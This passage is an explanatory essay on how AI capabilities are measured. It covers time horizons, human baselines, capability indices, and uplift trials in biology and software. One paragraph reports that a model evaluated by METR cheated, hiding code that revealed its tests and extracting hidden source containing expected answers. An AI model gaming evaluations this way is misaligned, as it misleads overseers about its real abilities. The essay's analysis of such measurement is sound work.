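This curve is unusually flat. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a shorter 50% horizon (173 minutes) but a slightly longer 80% horizon (32 minutes). Which model has the longer horizon therefore depends on how reliable the user needs the model to be.

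Many employers would want a 99% success rate. That means odds of 99 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 99 is 4.595. Dividing this by the slope puts the 99% horizon 11.3 doublings below the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5, it would be about 7 seconds.

That figure is not credible, because at 7 seconds the suite consists of one-step questions (such as which file is likely to contain a password) that have little in common with an afternoon of programming. The result also depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. In a review of its modelling choices, METR (2026) found that the logistic fit is very sensitive to results on very easy tasks and tends to be too flat. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If both of the largest changes applied to Opus 4.5, its 50% and 80% horizons would be 188 and 54 minutes, and the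 same calculation would put its 99% horizon at about 3 minutes, 27 times as long as the first estimate. The original suite had hardly any tasks of around that length.

Faulty tasks limit even a perfect system's score, as wrong answer keys do in exams. This matters most at high success rates. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

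Even the 50% figure is easy to misread, because a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone with a particular two-hour task in mind may therefore learn more from having the model try it a few times than from the horizon.

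### Whose hours the horizon counts

A time horizon still depends on which people researchers choose to time. Kwa and colleagues gave some real issues from their own software to both its maintainers and outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes.

The models' results were consistent with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A "one-hour task" on this scale is therefore one that takes a capable newcomer an hour, and someone who knows the code might do it in 3 to 12 minutes. An employer will expect too much if they take a five-hour horizon to mean that a model can do most of a day's work for an employee who already knows the code.

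The scale also assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for models. This assumption is related to measurement invariance and holds well on average, but it can be badly wrong for a single task. One of the issues only required adding simple comments to ten files, which maintainers did in under five minutes, but the models failed in all of their roughly 30 attempts.

Kwa and colleagues also studied what besides length makes a task hard for a model. They listed 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a limited resource, an irreversible mistake or surroundings that change during the task, and counted how many each task had. Among tasks of the same length, each additional kind lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. Success rates rose about equally fast on the messier and the cleaner tasks, which is some reassurance about the trend. But the average task had a messiness score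 of 3.2 and none scored above 8, while Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

People score oddly low on the time-horizon scale, even though human completion times define it. Kwa and colleagues calculated a horizon of about an hour and a half for their human participants, although they paid for up to eight hours per task. Taken literally, this gives Opus 4.5 three times the horizon of the experts who set the task lengths. Kwa and colleagues think the human figure is artificially low because participants could earn more by giving up early and moving to another task. That is a good reason to distrust the human figure and not to treat a model's horizon as evidence that it outperforms people.

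Failed attempts don't count towards a task's length. On long tasks, where often fewer than half of the participants succeeded, the recorded length is based only on those who finished, so it is probably too short. This makes the models' horizons look shorter than they should.

### Running out of long tasks

To measure a long horizon, METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail about half of them. The larger suite that METR (2026) released in January had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. Only 5 of those 31 lengths came from timing people, and the rest are estimates.

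The new suite put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729. It raised the estimate for GPT-5 from 138 to 214 minutes and lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, although the models hadn't changed. In its later review, METR found that leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, lowers the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%.

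By May 2026, the best models were near the limit of what the suite could measure. METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its public list and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Cheating also makes time horizons difficult to measure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated on the same harness. In its intermediate submissions for one task, the model hid code that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon depends on how METR counts such attempts.

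| How cheating attempts count | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, suits someone who wants to know how often the model will complete tasks without cheating. It also best matches the human times, since METR recorded participants' screens to prevent cheating. But a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so 11.3 hours may understate its capability. Counting the cheating attempts as successes mixes the ability to program with the ability to find flaws in a test. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

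METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of others at software and research, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, because the time horizon was inconclusive.

In early September 2026, METR's public list still ended with Mythos Preview. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a newer model but estimates a different quantity, the time horizon without chain of thought (no-CoT), where the model has to answer without first writing out any reasoning. Its rough estimate for Astra is 15 to 40 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate, for mathematics only, is similar at 30 minutes. These figures can't be compared with METR's, which come from tests that let the model reason and use tools. Astra is also close to saturating this second suite.

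### Measuring difficulty by how many people succeed

Time is a natural unit for programming but a poor one for knowledge. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Mongolia won't work it out by thinking for longer. Romero and colleagues therefore measure an item's difficulty by the share of people who would get it right. If $p$ is the share of the world's population that would succeed, the item's level is

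$$L = -\log_B(p)$$

With $B = 10$, an item that one person in 10 can solve has level 1, and an item that one in 1,000 can solve has level 3. With each additional level, one-tenth as many people can solve the item. The paper also uses an older version of the formula that puts every item half a level higher, so the one-in-1,000 item would have level 3.5.

A single level per item would not show why the item is hard. Romero and colleagues use ADeLe, an annotation scheme that some of them had published earlier, to rate each item separately on 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, attention, understanding other minds, and several fields of knowledge. A language model uses a written rubric to give each demand a level from 0 to 5 or more, based on the item and its scoring rule but not on any AI system's answers. An arithmetic puzzle might get 3 for quantitative reasoning, 1 for attention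 and 0 for social knowledge.

The aim is to describe what a system can do by the level it reaches on each demand. A developer could then annotate a new task's demands and predict whether the system will succeed, even if nobody has tested people on that task. The developer couldn't predict this from a score above a human baseline on an old benchmark, because the score doesn't show which of the benchmark's demands the new task shares.

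### How a language model stands in for the world

Finding $p$ is difficult because nobody has given these items to a representative sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues start from public results of school tests, reasoning tests and a large British health study. They give a language model each item, a description of the people who took the test and their success rate, and ask it to estimate the success rate for the whole world.

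One item comes from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. The item gives a formula relating a man's steps per minute to the length of his pace, and asks how fast he walks if his pace is 0.80 metres. In the PISA sample, 19% got it right, which would be level 0.7. The language model has to adjust this figure for adults who have forgotten their algebra, people who never went to secondary school, young children, and people whose minds have declined with age. If its estimate were 5% of the world, the item would be at level 1.3.

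Romero and colleagues couldn't check such estimates directly, so they tested a smaller step. They gave five language models the success rate of a subgroup, such as the women or the younger participants, and asked for the rate among everyone who took the test. On ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. Assuming that everyone did as well as the subgroup would have given an error of about 7 points, so the models' adjustments helped.

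On TIMSS, a mathematics and science test for schoolchildren in dozens of countries, the average error was 12 to 16 points. The language models' estimates correlated with the true rates at about 0.5 to 0.7, while the unadjusted subgroup rates correlated at about 0.83. The estimates therefore ordered the questions by difficulty less accurately than the unadjusted rates the models had started from.

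TIMSS is the more worrying case because it is closer to the intended use. Extrapolating from one country's pupils to an international sample of pupils is a much smaller step than extrapolating from 15-year-olds at school to all living people, and the subgroup in the check was always part of the larger group. The test data are also public, so a language model could have seen some of the answers during training. The ICAR result shows that the method works when the groups are similar, but it doesn't support the estimates for the whole world.

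### Whether the levels mean the same thing

Romero and colleagues also used the estimates to check the rubric. For each kind of demand, they took the items on which no other demand had a higher level and compared the rubric's levels with those implied by the estimated share of people who succeed. If the rubric were calibrated to $B = 10$, success would be ten times rarer at each successive level.

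The base differed widely between abilities. It was about 5 for knowledge, 17 for attention, and 32 for *volume*, which is roughly how much material an item involves. Level 3 therefore corresponds to about one person in 130 for knowledge but one in 33,000 for volume. Comparing a system's raw levels across abilities would be badly misleading, and correcting this is the strongest reason for the calibration.

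For comprehension and spatial reasoning, the base was about 1, so according to the estimates, items that the rubric rates as harder were no harder for people. Romero and colleagues propose moving some levels down and writing more difficult items. Until someone does that, a high level for comprehension has no clear meaning in terms of people. For understanding other minds, success even rose slightly with rated difficulty, probably because there were too few hard items.

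Romero and colleagues list as a finding that, once the scales are comparable, current AI systems stand higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities. This is plausible, since models are trained on far more text than anyone could read. But the paper's results sections cover human test data and the calibration, not the levels of particular AI systems. Supporting the claim also requires a working scale for each of the other abilities, and the paper doesn't yet have one for comprehension or spatial reasoning.

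Even if the finding is right, it needs careful interpretation, because a population scale counts rare knowledge as difficult. Schoolchildren in Reykjavik can answer simple questions about Icelandic grammar, but only about 400,000 of the world's 8 billion people speak Icelandic, so such a question would be at level 4.3. A model that answers it has knowledge that is rare but that people don't find hard to acquire. Part of the models' lead in knowledge must come from questions like this.

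### Is the norming circular?

Romero and colleagues expect the objection that their method is circular. They answer that people could take the average human foot as a unit of length and use it to measure individual feet, and later tables and rooms. Nothing is wrong with defining a unit by a population and then measuring members of that population with it.

That answers one version of the objection. The more serious version is that language models rate the demands of each item and estimate how many people would succeed, and researchers would use the resulting scale to measure language models. In the foot example, the average came from measuring people's feet, whereas here the human success rates are estimated by a system of the type under test.

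Errors in the guesses could bias the result. If language models overestimate how many people know obscure facts, because such facts are common in their training text, items that test those facts would get levels that are too low, and the models' lead in knowledge would look smaller than it is. If they instead underestimate how easily people read a social situation, the models would get too much credit for social understanding. Nobody knows which errors have the larger effect. Romero and colleagues report that the estimates get worse with cultural distance, and warn that the scales may turn Western schooling into the standard of difficulty.

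Researchers could check the estimates directly by giving a few dozen of the items to a representative sample of people in several countries, including adults with little schooling. This would be far cheaper than testing people on every benchmark.

### Percentiles among educated adults

Burnell and colleagues propose to avoid the guessing by testing people directly. A representative sample of educated adults would do the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions and tools. The tasks would cover ten faculties, including perception, memory, learning, reasoning and social cognition. For each faculty, the system's score would be the percentage of the sample it outperforms.

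The choice of population affects how soon AI systems reach "human level". Romero and colleagues note that the world's population includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, so AI systems would reach that level sooner on their scale. Burnell and colleagues chose educated adults because they want to know how systems will cope with real situations, many of which require adult knowledge and schooling.

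Percentiles from a real sample are easier to trust than estimates for the world population, but they stop being useful near the top. In a sample of 1,000 adults, only ten are above the 99th percentile. The sample can't distinguish a system that one person in 10,000 could match from one that nobody could. Romero and colleagues' levels don't have this limit, but the highest ones depend entirely on estimates.

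This approach has an advantage over an ordinary human baseline because it gives a profile instead of one number. METR describes AI capabilities as "jagged" relative to people's, and expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. An average would hide this variation. Burnell and colleagues predict that a system with a significant weakness in even one of the ten faculties will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. The prediction is useful because it could turn out to be false. For example, a system might score below most people at attention and still do every office job that researchers tried it on.

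The prediction cannot be tested yet. The profiles that Burnell and colleagues show are of hypothetical systems, and they say that good tests are lacking for metacognition (knowing what one knows), attention, learning and social cognition. They also say that a profile does not replace testing a system on the job it is meant to do.

### An index that needs no people

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index leaves people out. It starts from the scores of many models on many benchmarks and looks for the set of numbers that best explains them all. In its simplest form, the model behind the index is

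$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply that benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 should score 50% on it, and a model with a capability of 150 should score about 73%.

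The formula is closely related to METR's, but METR sets a task's difficulty in advance by timing people, while Epoch AI has to estimate difficulty and capability together. A benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it, and a model counts as capable if it does well on hard benchmarks. These definitions depend on each other, but many models have taken many of the same benchmarks, so each score limits the possible estimates of difficulty and capability.

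The index can therefore predict a model's score on a benchmark it hasn't been tested on. It can also compare an old model with a new one when no single benchmark suits both, as long as models in between have been tested on some of the old model's benchmarks and some of the new one's. Human baselines can't do either. Once two models have beaten the experts on a test, the baseline no longer helps decide which is better, but the index can still distinguish them if someone writes harder benchmarks.

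The unit these methods produce has no outside meaning, since adding 50 to every capability and difficulty score would leave all the predictions unchanged. Kwa and colleagues also point out that one system's score may depend on how other systems performed. A time horizon, by contrast, is calculated for each model separately. Romero and colleagues likewise consider a population of AI models a volatile reference point because its members change so quickly.

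Like an overall MMLU score, the index also doesn't show differences between subjects, so a law firm could use it only to choose a few models to try first.

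## Trials and workplace data: whether test results predict effects

A law firm that chooses a model by its test scores still doesn't know whether its lawyers will do better work with it. To find out, someone has to measure *uplift*, the difference between what people achieve with an AI system and what similar people achieve without one. Biology is a useful case because researchers have compared models with experts on a test and then watched novices use the models in a laboratory. They worry that a model that outscores virologists could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus.

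### The virology test

SecureBio, a non-profit, released the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. It measures skill at fixing experiments that have gone wrong, which virologists can't learn from textbooks alone. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that about three dozen leading experts took parts of the test and scored 22% on average. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) gives the score of the leading model, OpenAI's o3, as 43.8%. METR (2026) reports that o3 beat 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialties.

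The experts averaged 22% under strict marking. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and the test-taker has to identify all the true ones, so one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. If a question has eight statements and mistakes on them are independent, someone who judges 83% of statements correctly would get about 23% of such questions right, because $0.83^8 \approx 0.23$. Someone who judges 90% correctly would get 43%. So although the model scored twice as high as the experts, it may have been only modestly better at judging individual statements.

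The baseline also depends on which questions a developer uses. Many of the test's questions include images, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers only those that don't. It gives an expert score of 21.1% on that subset and cautions against treating its results as performance on the whole test.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, studied whether people without training can make use of this ability. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered questions from the virology test and other written tests, alternating between tasks with language models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people, with scientific backgrounds and programming experience, did longer tasks on a computer. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without and beat the experts on three of the four tests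 that had an expert baseline. The comparison with experts slightly favored the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

The models often did better alone than the novices did with them. On the virology test, novices with models scored 28%, according to Hindustan Times, while o3, one of the models they could use, had scored 43.8% alone. The two figures may come from somewhat different sets of questions, but the novices would apparently have done better by submitting o3's answers. Later models have scored 55% to 61% alone, about as well as teams of top virologists.

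### The wet-lab trial

All these tasks ended with an answer on a screen. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested novices' work at a laboratory bench. Their trial was much larger than an earlier pilot, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done such work.

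Active Site, another non-profit in Cambridge, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had spent at most two weeks doing this kind of laboratory work. It randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests turned off. Participants came in for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

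The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues split the later tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models completed 21 of them.

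Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the data from all five tasks in the trial to estimate the effect on a typical task. They estimated that the success rate was 1.42 times as high with models, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, or from about a quarter fewer successes to more than twice as many. They planned this analysis only after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison, but it is probably the best single estimate of how much the models helped.

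The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters what share of each group would complete the core tasks.

| | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate predictions) | 8% | 16% |
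| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, although the groups of forecasters were small. Their largest error was expecting nearly a third of novices to succeed with only the internet and no AI, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

### Why the test score did not carry over

The trial was too small to reliably detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of showing it. Doubling the odds would raise the internet group's completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The trial can't rule out an increase of that size, which would matter a great deal to anyone worried about misuse.

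Chance is unlikely to explain why the forecasts were too high, though. With 4 successes out of 77, the true completion rate with these models is unlikely to be above 13%, and the median forecaster had expected 27%.

Many biologists would blame a lack of *tacit knowledge*, the practical know-how that people get from doing a thing and can't easily put into words, but the pattern across tasks doesn't fit this explanation well. The organisers had expected cell culture to be difficult because it requires sterile technique and the ability to recognise healthy cells, yet more than half of the participants managed it even without a model. They did much worse at assembling DNA, part of which is a puzzle that can be solved at a desk. The explanation does fit the finding that participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model.

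Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined this puzzle with colleagues from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. Participants had to choose the right DNA fragments from a small library before assembling them. Of the 60 people in the language-model group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, which made the problem look like poor lab technique. But many had requested several fragments, of which only some were right, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used a combination and a method that could have worked.

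By that count, 31 of the 48 people who failed after requesting materials had a plan that could not have worked, however skilled they were. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 41% succeeded and the other 17 failed. That success rate is a generous estimate of how the others would have done with better advice, because some of the 29 were presumably also better at laboratory work. Practical skill mattered, but so did bad advice on a problem that required no laboratory work. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

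A virologist would have caught some of those errors. The virology test doesn't measure whether a user can catch errors, because its questions are already in an expert's words and nobody has to act on the answers. A novice has to work out what to ask, notice when the reply is wrong and decide what to ask next. Hong and colleagues found that 40% of the language-model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of the cells might have been the most useful thing to show a model. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture, but that is hard to interpret, since people who are stuck tend to ask more questions.

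The last explanation is that the trial used older models. It ended in August 2025, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found and handle badly written questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift. After learning the results, the forecasters also expected success rates to rise with later models, but only gradually. Their median prediction for the group with models was 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% if someone repeated it in 2030. Active Site has scheduled a follow-up for later in 2026, which should help show whether the models' age explains the result.

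Newer evidence comes from written protocols. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic gave its Opus and Mythos models to biologists with doctorates, who wrote better protocols much faster than biologists with only the internet. Every protocol still contained an error that would have made the experiment fail. Developers use results like these when they set thresholds for biological risk, but nobody has yet published a trial of experts doing such work in a laboratory with and without a model.

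### Programmers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025) reports the best-known trial in software. Sixteen developers did 246 real tasks on projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

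These developers were the kind a model helps least. When METR timed people for its horizon measurements, a project's maintainers finished tasks many times faster than contractors new to it. A developer who already knows which line to change gains little from a tool that has to search for it, and still has to read what the tool wrote.

METR started a second study in August 2025 with newer tools. Developers who had returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less, though neither result excluded an effect of zero. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some refused to take part and others held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Both choices make AI look less useful than it is, and in February 2026 METR said it would change the design.

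Other researchers count what developers produce. In a July 2026 study of 802 developers, He and colleagues reported 2.09 times as many pull requests. A pull request, which is a proposed change to a program's code, may contain a month's work or one corrected typo. The doubling is too large to dismiss, but it could come partly from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces.

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that tracked software from coding through to release and download. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

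Those figures are less contradictory than they look. Suppose that writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and that the rest goes on deciding what to build, testing, reviewing and fixing. If AI makes the writing 2.8 times as fast (a rise of 180%) and changes nothing else, the time per release falls to

$$0.64 + \frac{0.36}{2.8} \approx 0.77$$

of what it was, and a team can make about 30% more releases. The 36% is only an assumption that happens to fit. Still, the sum shows how a very large gain on one part of a job can shrink to a small gain on the whole without any fault in the model. The speed of writing would have to become infinite for releases to rise by even 56%.

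Downloads are a further step away, because they depend on whether anyone wanted more software. A company that expects its sales to double because its programmers write twice as much code is combining two sound inferences into an unsound one, a mistake Reynolds warns about.

### Single tasks and whole projects

Tests of paid work also cover only part of a job. OpenAI's GDPval (2025) uses tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. A professional writes each task, supplies the files and produces an answer. Other professionals in the same occupation then compare that answer with a model's, without knowing which is which. When OpenAI released the test in September 2025, these graders had judged the best model's work to be as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 83.0% for its GPT-5.4.

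The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released a month after GDPval, gave nearly the opposite impression. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video and game development. Half of the projects had taken more than about 11 hours. Human evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept each AI system's work, and they judged the best system's work acceptable on 2.5% of the projects. That figure is a year old, and newer systems have probably done better.

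Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published another low result in July 2026. The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) reports that popular language models scored below 25% on job tasks from more than 50 industries. Whether that is far from human level depends on how people score on the same tasks, and professionals can do surprisingly badly on tests of their own work.

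*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes how Mercor hired 12 licensed accountants to do simplified versions of tasks from its accounting benchmark. They had to go through a company's files at the end of a month, find the right figures and produce a table. The accountants averaged about 37%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts and took less than ten minutes each time, while most human attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Eighteen months earlier, the best models had scored below the accountants' average.

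Mercor sells data for training and testing AI systems, so it benefits when companies take such tests seriously. But Barton is candid about the limits. The benchmark's designers had built the original tasks to defeat models by adding interdependent requirements that were easy to miss. One overlooked number could ruin an accountant's score. The designers had expected only 30% from a junior accountant and 55% from a mid-level one. (Mercor calls its participants junior, although they averaged five and a half years of experience.) The accountants also lacked the colleagues to ask and the knowledge of the client that they would have had at work.

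This kind of test mostly measures close reading of many files, which models do very well and tired people do badly. The result is good evidence that a firm could give this part of the month-end work to a model, but weak evidence that a model could handle the accountant's other duties, such as finding out from a client why a figure is missing.

These results differ from those of the Remote Labor Index for several reasons. In GDPval and Mercor's study, people had already defined the task, collected the files and described the output. That work is a large part of many jobs, and the model didn't have to do it. A freelancer's project also comes with a brief, but the brief leaves many more choices open, and an early mistake can spoil everything that follows.

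The same system can score high on single tasks and very low on projects, because long projects give it more chances to fail. A system that does acceptable work on 83% of single tasks would complete only about 2.4% of projects that need twenty such tasks in a row, if the results were independent and nobody corrected its mistakes. GDPval's 83% is a rate of wins and ties, not of acceptable work, so the closeness of this 2.4% to the 2.5% project score is a coincidence.

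The human baselines also differ. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects that a freelancer had finished, so people score 100% by construction. It leaves out freelancers who missed the deadline or lost the client. If Mercor had kept only the accountants' successful attempts, its human baseline would have been 100% instead of 37%. Many of the freelance projects also required video, audio or three-dimensional models, which language models handle less well than text and spreadsheets.

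Laboratory work gives a cleaner test of how much it matters who defines the task. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 real decisions from the records of drug discovery and genomics laboratories, gave AI agents everything the scientists knew at the time, and asked them what to do next. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the marking criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. Adding a one-sentence hint showed that they had the knowledge they needed but did not recognise which facts in the records mattered. A well-specified question already identifies those facts.

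The study comes from a company, Gamow Labs, and scores agents against one laboratory's decisions, which may not have been the only good ones. Other scientists might also score well below 100%. But the study uses the newest models, so this gap can't be due to old technology.

### When the test is the effect

In persuasion, a single measurement can both compare AI with people and show its effect in the world. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers. The AI systems were more persuasive than the debaters and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

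The canvassing result shows directly that AI could raise money, because participants gave it. In the wet-lab trial, the models could affect work on the virus only through a novice, who had to carry out the procedures and use their own judgement. The recipient of a persuasive message needs no training for it to work.

An experiment still leaves out part of the job, because its participants have agreed to take part, whereas a canvasser first has to get a stranger to stop and a chatbot has to get one to reply. People may also become more wary once they expect such messages. Both problems make it harder to predict how much money an AI fundraiser would collect over a year, but that prediction is much less uncertain than predicting from a virology score whether an AI could help produce a virus.

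### Testing people and systems together

If it is hard to predict from a system's own score how much it will improve people's work, evaluators could measure the improvement directly. In their position paper *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (2025), Haupt and Brynjolfsson call for "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI systems solve tasks together. In one version, many people would do the same writing or coding task with different models, and evaluators would compare the results.

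Kulveit and colleagues propose three tiers of testing. Developers would run every new model on ordinary benchmarks by itself. They would then use simulated users, which are AI models trained to behave like people, to try out ways for people and the model to work together. Only systems close to release would need tests with real participants. These tests would measure the quality of the work, how much the participants learned, how hard they had to think, and whether they trusted the system about as much as it deserved.

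Part of their case is that testing a system alone would greatly underestimate the risk of misuse, because a real attacker would be a person using a model. The biology results so far suggest that it overestimates the risk. On the written tests, the models did better alone than with novices, and the novices in the laboratory achieved far less than the test scores had led people to expect. This doesn't weaken the case for testing people and models together, because an error in either direction is a reason to do so.

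The simulated users are a weaker part of the plan. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that such models probably show less bias, tiredness and variety than people do, and would use them only for screening. In the wet-lab trial, novices failed partly because they couldn't tell wrong answers from right ones. A language model playing a novice may know too much to make the same mistake, which would be a worse problem.

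Not every system needs to be tested with a human partner. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of driverless cars, which have to be safe by themselves. Mercor had planned its accounting study to measure uplift, but the models scored 100% alone, so a person could not improve the result. As models take over more well-specified tasks, evaluators will learn more from joint tests about the work around those tasks.

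It can also be hard to separate an AI system's contribution from that of the people working with it. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a project in which GPT-5 designed experiments for Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory. After six rounds, the cost of making a test protein was $422 per gram, 40% below the previous record of $698. The scientists had chosen the problem and set the limits. The biggest improvement came when they gave GPT-5 internet access and analysis tools, but they also improved two of the biological ingredients at the same time. Because no second team worked on the same problem without GPT-5, nobody can tell how much of the 40% reduction came from GPT-5 and how much from the scientists.

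A trial with a control group solves that problem. METR's post, by one of the organisers of the wet-lab trial, puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million. Estimates for two biology benchmarks are $0.4 million for the virology test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. By those figures the trial wasn't unusually expensive, but repeating it for the next model would require new participants, whereas a benchmark can be reused at very little cost. By a standard calculation, a trial would need more than 300 people per group, about four times as many as Active Site had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

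Time is the harder constraint. The trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. In medicine, *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) also found a delay, with the median randomised trial testing a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint. In its post, METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to check what the faster benchmarks mean. Developers would release models in between and tighten the safeguards if a trial found more uplift than expected. This plan stops working once developers publish a model's weights, because they can no longer change its safeguards.

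## Describing AI systems as optimisation processes

Contests, exams and trials all need people to set a baseline, time the tasks or form a control group. Epoch AI's index needs none, but its unit has no meaning outside the index. In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure that involves no people and has a definite unit. It treats a system as an *optimisation process*, meaning anything that reliably pushes outcomes towards those that rank high by some criterion. It records how small a share of the possible outcomes ranks at least as high as the one the process achieves.

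### The size of the target

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky starts from a ranking of the possible outcomes and a way of measuring how large a set of outcomes is, which may simply mean counting them. *Optimisation power* is then

$$-\log_2\left(\frac{\text{outcomes at least as good as the one achieved}}{\text{all possible outcomes}}\right)$$

The fraction is the chance that a random pick would do at least as well. The logarithm converts it into bits, so each additional bit halves the fraction, and 20 bits is about one in a million. Yudkowsky uses logarithms because the fractions are often extremely small. For example, someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

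Suppose a delivery driver has to visit ten cities and return to the first. The driver can visit the other nine in 362,880 orders, but every route is as long backwards as forwards, so there are 181,440 distinct round trips. A program that finds the shortest one has an optimisation power of log₂(181,440), or about 17.5 bits, while a program that finds a route among the best 1,000 has about 7.5 bits.

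Those ten bits may be worth very little to the driver. If the shortest route is 2,000 km long and the thousandth shortest is 2,020 km, taking the shortest saves 1% of the distance. With other cities, the same ten bits might save 500 km. Bits measure how rare a good result is, which may not match how valuable it is.

Armstrong (2012) objected in *How to measure optimisation power*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that an AI system is nothing to fear if its solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. One commenter replied that this is a fact about the problem, because little improvement is possible in that direction. Another gave an example in which half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 out of a possible 1, so one bit of optimisation is enough to reach 0.99 and a hundred more can add only 0.01.

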